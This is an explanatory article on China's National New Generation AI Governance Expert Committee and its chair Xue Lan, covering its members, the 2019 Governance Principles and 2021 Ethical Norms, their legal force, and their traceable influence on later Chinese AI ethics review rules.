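# China's National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee and its chair, Xue Lan

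## How the committee was set up, who sat on it and how it drafted

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, "the committee") is a small group of Chinese scholars and company executives that advises the government on governing artificial intelligence. It works under China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST, 科技部), and its chair is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee dates from early 2019 and has published two texts. The first, the Governance Principles of 17 June 2019, sets out eight principles for "responsible AI". The second, the Ethical Norms of 25 September 2021, has 25 articles and applies those principles to the people and organisations that manage, develop, supply and use AI.

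Both texts are soft law, meaning published standards of conduct that no authority can enforce by penalty. A company that ignores the Governance Principles risks little beyond its reputation, unless the same conduct also breaks a binding Chinese law or regulation, which can lead to a fine.

The committee sits under MOST, whose main work is planning and funding research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates industry, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet. CAC later drafted the country's first binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. The committee's place under a research ministry is therefore relevant to judging its influence on regulation.

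The committee grew out of the New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Besides industrial goals, the plan set a timetable for rules. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study by MERICS, a German think tank on China, the country was to have a first set of laws, ethical norms and policies and a framework for assessing security by 2025, and a comprehensive system by 2030. The plan also called for more research on legal, ethical and social questions and for codes of conduct for people who design AI products. In 2018 President Xi Jinping asked for the "healthy development" of AI through laws, ethics and institutions. MOST explained the committee in much the same language a year later. Technology Times lists the ministry's reasons as healthy development, research on AI's legal, ethical and social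 issues, and an active part in global governance.

The committee's Chinese name has several English translations. The English text of the principles in China Daily is signed "National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence", while Technology Times uses "professional committee" and other writers prefer "specialist committee".

### Who founded it, and when

Most accounts credit the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) with founding the committee. The minister, Wang Zhigang, did so at a conference in Tianjin in May 2019, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展* (吴, 黄 and 龚, 2020), a survey of Chinese AI ethics co-written by committee member Huang Tiejun, also credits MOST. The committee's own Chinese announcement, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019), more precisely names the founder as the office that carries out the 2017 AI plan,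 usually called the Promotion Office in English. Murphy, a translator at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes that office as a body of representatives from 15 ministries and commissions, formed at a meeting MOST held on 15 November 2017.

The two versions hardly conflict, since MOST leads the office. In October 2019 Li Meng, then a vice-minister at MOST, listed the committee among the ministry's steps to carry out the plan, according to the news site Huanqiu (环球网) in *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). Formally, though, the committee's parent body spans many ministries. It is unknown whether the other ministries had any say in choosing the members or read the drafts.

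Sources differ on whether the committee started in February or March 2019. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February. Wang Zhigang and Xue Lan himself both said March, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), the English version of the principles by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy. The two dates may refer to different events. *Ethical A.I. in China*, a set of lecture slides by the doctoral student Pingjing Yang, dates Xue's appointment as head of the committee to 15 February 2019 and the committee's first meeting to 26 March.

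Slides alone are weak evidence for the February date, but Murphy, citing MOST's website, records that the Promotion Office held its annual work conference that same day. The office most likely created the committee and named its chair at the conference, and people who say March probably mean the first meeting, though this is an inference.

All the members of the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, a separate body easily confused with the governance committee, attended the same conference. Wang had announced the advisory committee in November 2017 to advise on the big national AI projects. Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering led its 27 members, most of them senior scientists and five of them from industry. One member, Min Wanli, told a Chinese business newspaper that its job meant above all the growth of the AI industry. Xue Lan is the only person on both committees'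 lists, and he had been advising on AI development for over a year when MOST's circle picked him to chair the governance group.

### The members

When the principles came out in June 2019, New America published a list of seven members and their employers. The table adds details of their posts from other reports.

| Member | Employer in June 2019 | Post or field |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan (薛澜), chair | Tsinghua University | Dean of Schwarzman College; public policy |
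| Li Renhan (李仁涵) | Shanghai University | Professor |
| Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) | Peking University | Technical AI research |
| Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) | East China University of Political Science and Law | Dean of the Institute of Political Science (as of 2020) |
| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Professor at the Institute of Automation |
| Zhou Bowen (周伯文) | JD.com, an e-commerce company | Executive |
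| Yin Qi (印奇) | Megvii, a facial recognition company | Executive |

Four of the seven came from universities, two from business and one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020) is the source for Gao's post. Yang gives Li Renhan's employer as Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but New America and Liu's report from the launch both give Shanghai University.

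Two of the committee's members were company executives. Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, a China Daily report, leaves the companies out and describes the committee as experts from "different universities and research institutions". MERICS, by contrast, treats the two executives as proof that Chinese firms help to write policy directly. That seems right, though incomplete. Megvii sold facial recognition, one of the most contested uses of AI in China in 2019, and one of its executives helped to write the principles for the whole field. But nobody on the committee came from a consumer group or any other organisation that represents the people subject to such systems.

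Yang's slide lists the people who attended the committee's first meeting on 26 March, and could be mistaken for a list of nine members. It includes Kai-Fu Lee, the investor and AI scientist who runs Sinovation Ventures, and the vice-minister Li Meng. Neither is among the seven members New America names, and it describes Lee as an outsider who reportedly sent written recommendations for the meeting. MERICS still counted seven members two years later. Lee probably attended as a guest and Li Meng as the ministry's representative, but no official membership list seems to be available to confirm this.

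Xue Lan had made his career in public policy, including technology policy. His Tsinghua University staff page, *薛澜*, lists his fields as public policy and management, science and innovation policy, crisis management and global governance. He took a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught as an assistant professor at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. From 2000 to 2018 he helped run its School of Public Policy and Management, first as associate dean and eventually as dean. By June 2019 he was dean of Schwarzman College, also at Tsinghua.

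### Drafting the Governance Principles

According to its announcement, the principles were the committee's key task for the year. Wang Zhigang told the Tianjin conference on 16 May that a text would be out soon. The text appeared on 17 June, only twelve weeks after the committee's first meeting.

The committee's announcement describes the procedure in one line. It lists an online call for suggestions, then repeated discussion among experts, then consultation with various parties, and says the result "gathered broad consensus" (凝聚了广泛共识). Technology Times reports that Zhang Xu, a deputy director of strategic planning at MOST, described the same steps to reporters and drew the same conclusion. Neither account says how many people answered the online call or whom the committee consulted. Lee's recommendations are the only outside contribution from a named person, and their content is not public.

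The drafts of the Governance Principles, the minutes of the meetings and the comments do not seem to be public either, so the claim of consensus cannot be checked. In the same weeks, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of companies and research institutes formed under MIIT's leadership, followed a more open process. On 31 May it published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in AI. Tai and Webster (2019), in *DigiChina Digest*, note that both members and the public had until 30 June to comment. Anyone could later compare the final pledge with the draft to see what had changed.

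The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by MOST and the city government, released a third document that spring, the "Beijing AI Principles", on 28 May. Zeng Yi led the academy's centre for AI ethics. MERICS credits him with a leading role in drafting several of the main Chinese documents of the period, and Yang lists both of the committee's texts among those that another research centre under Zeng contributed to. Harmony between humans and machines, a favourite idea of Zeng's, appears in both the Beijing principles and the first of the committee's eight principles. He probably contributed to the latter, but how the seven members divided the writing is unknown.

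It is equally hard to tell how much MOST contributed. Its officials joined committee members to present the principles to the press, and Li Meng had attended the committee's first meeting. Only the committee signed the text, but MERICS writes that MOST "issued" it and calls it the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to then. Attributing the principles to either body is defensible, since the members presumably wrote much of the text and the ministry had assigned them the task.

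### Drafting the Ethical Norms

The committee released its second text, the Ethical Norms, on 25 September 2021, more than two years after the first. MOST posted the norms a day later with a short notice, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). According to their opening lines, the norms are meant to carry out the 2017 AI plan and spell out the Governance Principles in more detail.

The notice again describes the procedure in one line, listing a special investigation of the subject (专题调研), a period of focused drafting (集中起草) and the soliciting of opinions (意见征询). It does not mention an online call like the one in 2019. The committee may not have held one this time, or the ministry may simply have left it out, because the list ends with 等 ("and so on"), as it did in the 2019 announcement. According to the notice, the drafters took full account of public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness.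 MOST did not explain how they had gauged that concern or what the investigation found.

The notice names no drafters either. MERICS had counted seven members only a few months before, so the same people may well have written the norms. As in 2019, there are no public drafts or comments showing who argued for what.

### Whether the committee is still at work

Two of the closing articles of the Ethical Norms gave the committee continuing work. Article 23 has it interpret the norms and guide their implementation, and Article 25 allows them to be revised as the economy and AI develop. The arrival of ChatGPT, a little over a year after the norms were issued, was surely the strongest reason to revise them. No revised version has come to light, and neither has a third text, a record of any meeting after September 2021 or a newer list of members.

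There is no announcement of the committee's end either, and its members still use the title. Xue's page at Tsinghua listed him as chair in September 2026, and the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue* calls him the committee's director. A conference biography, SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), lists Zeng Yi as a board member. In January 2026, his own list of posts, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, gave his time on the committee as "2019-". The missing end year is slight evidence that he was still a member, because the list gives end years for several posts he has left.

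Biographies that still give Xue the title of chair are weak evidence that the committee is active, because people seldom delete an honour and a committee that never meets can keep its chair for years. In March 2026, Xue and Li Meng spoke on the same panel about AI governance at a forum in Beijing. The organisers' brief, 中国发展研究基金会's *人工智能治理* (2026), introduces Li as a former vice-minister of science and technology and Xue as a professor and dean at Tsinghua, and does not mention the committee. This is only slight evidence that the committee is inactive, since speakers often go by their main job. It is unknown whether Xue's title still involves any work.

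## What the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms ask for

### The eight Governance Principles

Each of the 2019 Governance Principles has a four-character Chinese title and a paragraph of a few sentences, most of them so broad that hardly anyone would object. The table gives the most specific demand in each paragraph.

| Principle | Most specific demand |
|---|---|
| 1. Harmony and friendliness (和谐友好) | Avoid misuse of AI; prohibit abuse and malicious use |
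| 2. Fairness and justice (公平公正) | Eliminate bias and discrimination at every stage, from collecting data to using the product |
| 3. Inclusivity and sharing (包容共享) | Avoid monopolies over data and platforms |
| 4. Respect for privacy (尊重隐私) | Improve the ways people can revoke permission to use their data |
| 5. Safety/security and controllability (安全可控) | Gradually make AI systems auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy |
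| 6. Shared responsibility (共担责任) | Define who is accountable for what; tell people about possible risks and effects |
| 7. Open collaboration (开放协作) | Work towards an international framework, with respect for each country's own principles |
| 8. Agile governance (敏捷治理) | Find and resolve risks promptly; keep studying the risks of more advanced AI |

The committee addressed the principles to everyone involved in developing AI, but rarely made clear who has to do what. Most of the Chinese sentences have "AI development" as their subject or no subject. The fourth principle, for instance, calls for better ways to revoke consent but doesn't specify who should provide them. Only the sixth explicitly assigns duties to developers and users.

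The title of the fifth principle begins with *anquan* (安全), which can mean safety (a system does no harm by accident), security (a system is protected from attackers), or the security of the state or society. The DigiChina translation published by New America uses "secure/safe" in the title but only "security" at the end of the paragraph. The English version in China Daily uses "safety" in both places. The technical meaning is probably the main one here, since the paragraph is about robustness and resistance to interference. In the first principle, where *anquan* refers to society, China Daily uses "social security", which an English reader could easily mistake for welfare payments.

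*Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), the English version of Huang Tiejun's survey of Chinese AI ethics, describes a way to make systems auditable and traceable. It calls for "AI provenance", a record of the training data, model, algorithm and decision process behind a result. After an accident, an investigator could use the record to work out what went wrong and who was responsible. The survey also covers testing, mathematical verification and methods for explaining a model's decisions, but Wu, Huang and Gong considered such techniques not yet mature enough for widespread commercial use. That may be why the fifth principle includes the word "gradually".

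### Three other texts from the same spring

The Beijing AI Principles came out about three weeks before the committee's text, and committee member Zeng Yi was their lead drafter. The English version on the website of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, has 15 principles for research, use and governance. Much of the content is the same as in the committee's text, including the warning against data and platform monopolies and the call for a way to revoke data. But the Beijing text names artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as risks to study, while the committee referred only to "more advanced" AI. The Beijing text also urges caution about applications that could eliminate many jobs and calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", while the committee's text doesn't mention jobs or a race.

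The draft pledge of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance is more concrete in places. In New America's translation, Article 5 requires that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over. Article 9 says algorithms should not discriminate by race, gender, nationality, age or religious belief, and Article 10 commits companies to having projects reviewed by an ethics committee. The Governance Principles contain none of this. Danit Gal, an adviser to a UN panel on digital cooperation, compared the three Chinese texts in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Gal considered Article 10 unique worldwide because it brought oversight into a field of non-binding rules, but otherwise found the Chinese texts largely in line with foreign ones, apart from their interest in harmony between humans and machines.

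In Europe, an expert group appointed by the EU's executive had presented its own non-binding guidelines on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), they contain seven requirements:

- human oversight of AI systems
- reliable and secure technology
- protection of personal data
- openness about how systems work and reach decisions
- fair treatment of different groups
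- benefits for society and the environment
- clear responsibility for the results

Most of these have a counterpart among the eight principles. However, the committee left out redress for people harmed by AI, which the EU group wanted, and treated human oversight only as a quality that systems should gradually acquire. The EU list does not cover monopolies or gaps between regions. In July 2020, the EU group produced a self-assessment checklist for developers. As far as is known, the committee never published anything similar.

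Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, argue that the Chinese and European texts are similar only on the surface. They compare the eight Chinese principles with the seven European requirements, along with selected phrases, and explain the differences through philosophy, history, opinion surveys and science fiction. They conclude that the EU text limits AI to protect individuals, in the Enlightenment tradition, while the Chinese text directs AI toward benefiting society, in the Confucian tradition. They consider the two complementary and recommend adopting both.

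Part of Fung and Etienne's comparison holds up against the Chinese wording. The fifth principle does ask developers to "continuously improve" transparency, whereas the EU group wanted transparent processes from the start. But another of their main examples is weak. They contrast the EU demand that AI "must be fair" with a Chinese demand to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". That qualifier appears in the China Daily version they cite, but not in the Chinese, which has simply 消除偏见和歧视, "eliminate bias and discrimination". The English may still reflect the drafters' intent, since Zeng helped to produce both language versions, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*. The same English version is also harsher than the Chinese in places. On illegal collection of personal data, it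 has "strictly prohibited" where the Chinese has only 反对, "oppose".

The cultural explanation has problems too. Fung and Etienne point out that the EU text names groups by gender, ethnicity and disability, while the Chinese one refers to industries and regions. This is true of the Governance Principles, but China's industry alliance wrote a list of protected groups that same spring that looks very European. They also describe the Chinese approach as concerned with what AI does now, not what it might become, although the eighth principle calls for continuing research on more advanced AI. Their contrast between promoting and prohibiting seems right as a description of emphasis, but it is much less convincing as evidence of two separate moral traditions.

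### How the Ethical Norms are built

The Ethical Norms of 2021 are clearer about who should do what. The committee divided AI work into four kinds of activity, which Article 2 defines:

- **Management** means planning, making and carrying out policies, laws and standards, allocating resources, and supervision. Most of the people who do this are officials.
- **Research and development** runs from basic science to finished products.
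- **Supply** means producing, operating and selling AI products and services.
- **Use** means buying, consuming and operating them, so ordinary consumers have duties as well.

Article 3 sets six basic norms for all four activities: human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, responsibility, and ethical literacy. The 18 specific norms that follow cover management (Articles 5 to 9), research and development (10 to 13), supply (14 to 17), and use (18 to 22). The last three articles cover implementation.

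Article 3(4) has the strongest wording on human control. Humans must have full power to make their own decisions, and AI must always remain under human control. Humans have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or stop an AI system at any time. The article grants these rights to "humans" (人类) in general, which leaves open whether any individual user can stop a system or only the people who run it. Article 3(5) makes humans ultimately responsible, so a company could not blame its software for a harmful decision. It also calls for accountability mechanisms and requires everyone involved not to evade an investigation.

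Article 7 is unusual because it concerns the people who govern AI. It calls on them to define the limits of their own power and to respect privacy, freedom and dignity, and it prohibits improper uses of power that infringe the lawful rights of people or organisations. Fung and Etienne, using only the 2019 text, concluded that the Chinese guidelines protect people against commercial exploitation, while European protections are against the state. Article 7 makes that contrast less sharp, at least on paper. But it does not define "improper" or give anyone a way to complain.

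### What changed between 2019 and 2021

The biggest change is in human control. The 2019 principles treated "controllable" as a property of the technology, while the 2021 norms give people rights to refuse it, withdraw from using it and stop it. Article 12 of the norms also adds "verifiable" and "predictable" to the earlier list of qualities that AI systems should gradually acquire. The privacy provisions are more specific too, with a right to consent and a requirement to handle personal information with lawfulness, propriety, necessity and good faith.

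The 2021 norms add ethical literacy, which means people should learn about AI ethics and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks (Article 3(6)). Suppliers must now also tell users that a product or service uses AI (Article 16) and prepare for emergencies (Article 17). The sixth Governance Principle had called only for telling people about possible risks and effects. The norms also include rough equivalents of human takeover and ethics review, in Articles 3(4) and 13. Both were in the industry alliance's 2019 draft, but it is not known whether the committee took them from there.

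The 2021 norms moved some of the 2019 demands. Agile governance, the eighth principle in 2019, became a norm for managers in Article 5, and international cooperation went to Article 9. The warning against monopolies moved from the principle on inclusivity to the rules for suppliers in Article 14, where it became firmer but narrower. Suppliers "must not" (不得) use data or platform monopolies to disrupt orderly competition, whereas the 2019 text said there should be no such monopolies at all.

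Some of the 2021 norms are weaker or less explicit than the 2019 principles. The principles called for developers to "eliminate" bias, while Article 13 of the norms calls for them to avoid possible bias and "strive" for fairness, which is close to how Fung and Etienne had interpreted the earlier principle. The norms omit the call for a way to revoke consent to the use of personal data, although the list of data rights in Article 3(3) is open-ended and could include it. The committee also dropped the explicit reference to more advanced AI. Article 8 requires managers to assess potential risks and set up early warning, which may cover the same risks, but it does not single out future systems.

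### Human control in two English versions

Two English versions of Article 3(4) differ on human control of AI. In *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, AI is "always under human control" and people may "terminate" a system. *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, has "meaningful human control" and the right to "suspend" a system.

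Each is closer to the Chinese on one of the two points. The Chinese phrase is 处于人类控制之下, "under human control", with no word for "meaningful". The verb for stopping a system, however, is 中止, which in Chinese legal language normally means "suspend", while its homophone 终止 means "terminate".

The extra word "meaningful" matters because control can be nominal. A supervisor who watches 500 chatbot conversations at once arguably has them under human control, but has no real chance to notice a mistake and step in. Requiring meaningful control would rule this out. The AGORA text comes from the website of Zeng Yi's research centre, and Zeng (2022), in *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, wrote that AI "should remain under meaningful human control". So at least one committee member seems to favour the stricter standard. The other members may have agreed, but the Chinese text does not include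 the word.

### A chatbot company under the norms

Suppose a company develops a customer-service chatbot and sells it to an online furniture shop. Articles 10 to 17 apply to the company because it both develops and supplies AI. The shop is a user because it bought the chatbot, and probably also a supplier because it operates the service for its own customers.

While building the chatbot, the company gets mostly encouragement:

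- **Article 10** asks it to review its own work and avoid unethical research. (The English version in AGORA has "self-censorship" here, but the meaning is self-review.)
- **Article 11** gives a firm answer on training data, such as old customer chats: obey the data laws. The company had to do that anyway. The article also asks for accurate and complete data, without a threshold.
- **Article 12** asks for an explainable system, but only gradually. A chatbot whose answers nobody can explain would not clearly fall short.
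- **Article 13** matters if the chatbot serves speakers of a regional dialect badly. The company should strengthen ethics review and try to avoid bias, but could still sell the product with the flaw.

The rules become firmer once the chatbot is on sale. Under Article 14 the company must not infringe anyone's intellectual property, and under Article 15 it must not sell a product that falls below quality standards, though the article does not specify which standards. Article 16 is the clearest. Customers should be told that they are dealing with AI and what the chatbot can and cannot do. They should also have an easy way to leave "AI mode", but the article does not require the company to provide a human agent, so closing the chat window might count.

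Suppose the chatbot wrongly promises refunds to a thousand customers. Under Article 17, the company should have an emergency procedure and a plan for compensating losses, monitor the system and respond to feedback. The article sets no amount or deadline. It is also unclear whether the company or the shop should pay, because Article 3(5) requires only that responsibilities be clear and that humans ultimately bear them.

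Articles 18 to 22 apply to the shop and, in part, to its customers. The shop should assess the chatbot before using it (Article 18) and respect people's right not to use AI (Article 19). Closing the telephone line and leaving customers with only the chatbot would probably conflict with that right. The case for keeping the line is stronger for customers who struggle with chatbots, because Article 3(2) calls for alternatives for vulnerable groups "as needed". Article 20 forbids using the chatbot to defraud customers. Anyone who finds a security flaw should report it (Article 21), and the shop's staff should learn how to run the system and handle emergencies (Article 22).

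The management norms (Articles 5 to 9) would matter mainly if a regulator became involved. An inspector who copied the shop's customer records for private purposes would violate Article 7.

### Legal force

The Ethical Norms set no penalty for a company that hides that its chatbot is AI. CSET notes in its introduction that the document neither explains how it will be enforced nor mentions punishments. Words such as "must not" (不得) and "prohibit" (禁止) therefore show how seriously the committee took a point, but carry no legal sanction of their own. The research and development chapter contains neither term, which suggests that the committee wanted to be most lenient with developers. Some of the firmest articles, including 11 and 20, also refer to existing laws, which authorities can enforce regardless of the norms.

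The 2021 norms carry no penalties, but Article 25 put them into effect on the day of publication. AGORA lists them as "proposed", which is a mistake, and says they apply mainly to the private sector, despite a whole chapter on management. Its entry for the 2019 text, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, lists that text as "enacted", although it is just as non-binding and has no article on taking effect. Zeng more accurately describes both texts as national guidelines.

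The committee interprets the norms, so the furniture shop could in theory ask it whether leaving "AI mode" means reaching a person. But Article 23 sets out no procedure for asking and does not oblige the committee to answer. Under Article 24, government departments at every level, companies, universities, research institutes and associations "may" (可) write more specific norms and measures of their own, but are not required to.

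## Which later Chinese rules can be traced to the committee

Three kinds of evidence could link a later Chinese rule to the committee: a citation of the Governance Principles or the Ethical Norms, wording that first appeared in them, or an origin in the same ministry or with the same people. A citation is the strongest evidence. Repeated wording is weaker, because Chinese officials share a stock of phrases. In 2019 the committee wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全可靠可控), but Xi Jinping had used the same three words in a speech the year before, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A shared ministry or member shows only that the committee had an opportunity to influence the rule.

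### Voluntary uptake by companies

In 2020, according to Dou's report, Xue Lan said that companies had written internal policies based on the Governance Principles, though he also complained that China's rules on data were unfinished. His claim about companies is plausible, but he was judging his own committee's work, and a company could have taken a policy on privacy and fairness from almost any AI ethics text of the time. His complaint also points to a limit of voluntary rules, because the fourth principle opposes illegal collection of personal data, which means less while the law on data is incomplete.

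MERICS was more sceptical in its 2021 study, arguing that lofty principles compete with conflicting incentives. The state asks companies for restraint, but it also wants a world-leading AI industry and uses AI for mass surveillance. A facial recognition company like Megvii could endorse all eight principles and still lose business by applying them strictly. This is a good reason not to treat a written policy as a change in conduct, though it doesn't show that Xue was wrong about the internal policies.

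Companies were also hearing from groups other than the committee. In July 2021, China's first white paper on "trustworthy AI" was published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, and a research lab at JD.com, which had an executive on the committee in 2019. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) describes the white paper's definition of the term as very similar to American and European ones. It also reports that MOST was encouraging leading technology companies to set up ethics review committees and audit their own products, an idea that was not in the Governance Principles. The evidence that the committee changed what companies do is therefore weak.

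### Ethics review

The strongest case for the committee's influence is in ethics review, the examination of a research or technology project by an ethics committee. But MOST had already published draft guidelines in July 2021, two months before the Ethical Norms, that called on universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal review committees. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued them in March 2022 as opinions on the ethics of science and technology, with AI as one of three areas of particular concern. Article 13 of the Ethical Norms, which calls for stronger ethics review, was probably part of the same effort at MOST.

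In September 2023 MOST and nine other bodies turned the opinions into a procedure, the trial measures for science and technology ethics review, which cover all fields. Under Article 4, an organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. MIIT published a draft specifically for AI in August 2025. The final AI measures are dated 20 March 2026, and MIIT announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

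None of these three texts lists the Ethical Norms among its legal bases. The opening article of the 2025 draft of the AI measures, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), names the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures, and the final version names the same three. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) also traces the AI measures to the opinions and the 2023 measures. In Yao (2026), *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, industry expert Wei Yiming similarly calls the AI measures an extension and refinement of the existing framework for science and technology ethics.

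The science and technology bureau of Chongqing, a large municipality in south-western China, lists the Ethical Norms by name as a basis for its ethics review guidelines, alongside national laws and measures. The guidelines were issued in December 2024 and have been in force since February 2025. They seem to be the only later official rule that names the Norms, but they show that drafters can cite soft law as a basis for official rules.

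Chongqing also copied the committee's definitions of managing, developing, supplying and using AI almost word for word. The committee had made them broad because it was offering advice to everyone, but Chongqing uses them to determine which activities need ethics review. Read literally, the guidelines would require a review when a research institute buys an AI program or an official drafts an AI policy. The bureau can hardly have wanted that, and Article 27 describes the guidelines as general guidance over which other laws and rules take precedence. The copying is clear evidence of the committee's influence, though only on one local document. The committee had invited such borrowing in Article 24 of the Ethical Norms.

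### Borrowed wording in the 2026 measures

The national AI measures don't cite the committee, but their wording is close to that of the Ethical Norms in places. The table compares the basic principles in the four texts.

| Basic principle | Ethical Norms, 2021 | General measures, 2023 | AI draft, 2025 | AI measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness and justice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
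| Right to life | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable control of risks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Openness and transparency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Privacy and security | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Intellectual property | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ethical literacy | Yes | No | No | No |

The drafters of the AI measures evidently started from the five general principles of 2023. Apart from intellectual property, which they later dropped, everything they added is also a basic norm in the committee's text. The two additions they kept, 保护隐私安全 (protect privacy and security) and 确保可控可信 (ensure controllability and trustworthiness), match the committee's headings character for character.

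In 2023, the opening article's aim was to "promote responsible innovation" (促进负责任创新). In 2026, this was expanded to promoting "fair, just, harmonious, safe and responsible innovation" (促进公平、公正、和谐、安全和负责任创新). The four added adjectives appear in the same order in Article 1 of the Ethical Norms.

The drafters of the measures most likely used the Ethical Norms, or something that had borrowed from them, because four words in the same order and two identical headings are unlikely to be a coincidence. MOST's part in the measures makes this more likely, though it is unknown whether any committee member helped to write them. Both texts could also have taken these phrases from a third, and "controllable" and "trustworthy" were common terms by 2021.

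Article 15 of the measures has reviewers check whether users can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operations. But it omits the boldest part of the Ethical Norms, the right to refuse an AI service or stop a system.

### How review works under the 2026 measures

The measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, and to any other project for which existing law requires an AI ethics review. For example, if a start-up in China were developing an AI system that adjusts patients' insulin doses without asking a doctor, the project leader would have to apply for review because the system may pose ethical risks to life and health.

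The project leader applies to the start-up's own ethics committee. If the company has none, or its committee isn't able to do the review, the project leader applies to an outside service centre commissioned by the company. Local authorities and ministries may set up these centres. A developer without an employer must use one. The application must describe the algorithm, the data sources, the tests and the intended users, and include a risk assessment and an emergency plan.

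At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and together they must cover AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. The start-up then has three working days to appeal. A project with no more risk than everyday life could go through a simplified procedure with only two reviewers.

The insulin system would also need a second review by outside experts. An explainer in 中国电子报, a newspaper for the electronics industry, lists three kinds of project that do:

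- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks

The experts also have 30 days to check whether the first decision followed the rules and was reasonable. If the project goes ahead, the ethics committee should normally check on it at least every six months and can suspend or end it.

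A start-up that skipped all this would break the measures, but the measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers to penalties under other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Any penalty would depend on which of those laws the start-up had also broken. The 2025 draft had named only the law on scientific progress, so the final version gives regulators more laws to use.

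It is still unclear how strictly officials will apply the measures. In May 2026 MIIT began a pilot programme in provincial-level regions that already host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The programme is meant to find practical ways to carry out the reviews.

### The internet regulator's rules

The CAC's binding AI rules have little visible connection to the committee. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) worked backwards from the finished texts to find where their terms and requirements came from.

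The rules on recommendation algorithms, signed on 31 December 2021, began with the party's worries about Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm to choose each reader's stories. Party newspapers attacked the app in 2017, and in 2018 CAC had it removed from app stores for three weeks. Protections for delivery workers came after a magazine article in September 2020 described couriers running red lights to meet deadlines set by algorithms. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry over it led to those provisions.

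The rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered content, go back to a face-swapping video that spread online in February 2019. The term came from the technology company Tencent, whose policy institute promoted it in 2020 as a less alarming alternative to "deepfakes". CAC signed the final rules in November 2022.

MOST signed neither set of rules. CAC issued the first with MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator, and the second with MIIT and the police ministry. MOST signed a broader CAC document of 17 September 2021, a three-year plan for governing algorithms. Sheehan thinks MOST and MIIT probably asked for its references to trustworthy algorithms and company ethics committees. If so, MOST influenced CAC's plans, but that isn't evidence that the committee did.

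Individual members may have had some influence. CAC sometimes consults more than 100 experts on a single regulation and does not always publish their names. Sheehan lists Xue Lan among the notable scholars in China's debates on AI governance. It is not known whether CAC consulted him or any other member on these rules.

#### The right to switch off recommendations

One provision of the recommendation rules, which lets users turn off algorithmic recommendations in an app or on a website, looks as if it came from the committee. It resembles the right in the Ethical Norms to leave an interaction with AI.

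The Ethical Norms cannot be the source of the option to switch off recommendations. CAC included that option in the draft it published on 27 August 2021, and the norms came out on 25 September, so if either body borrowed from the other, the committee borrowed from CAC.

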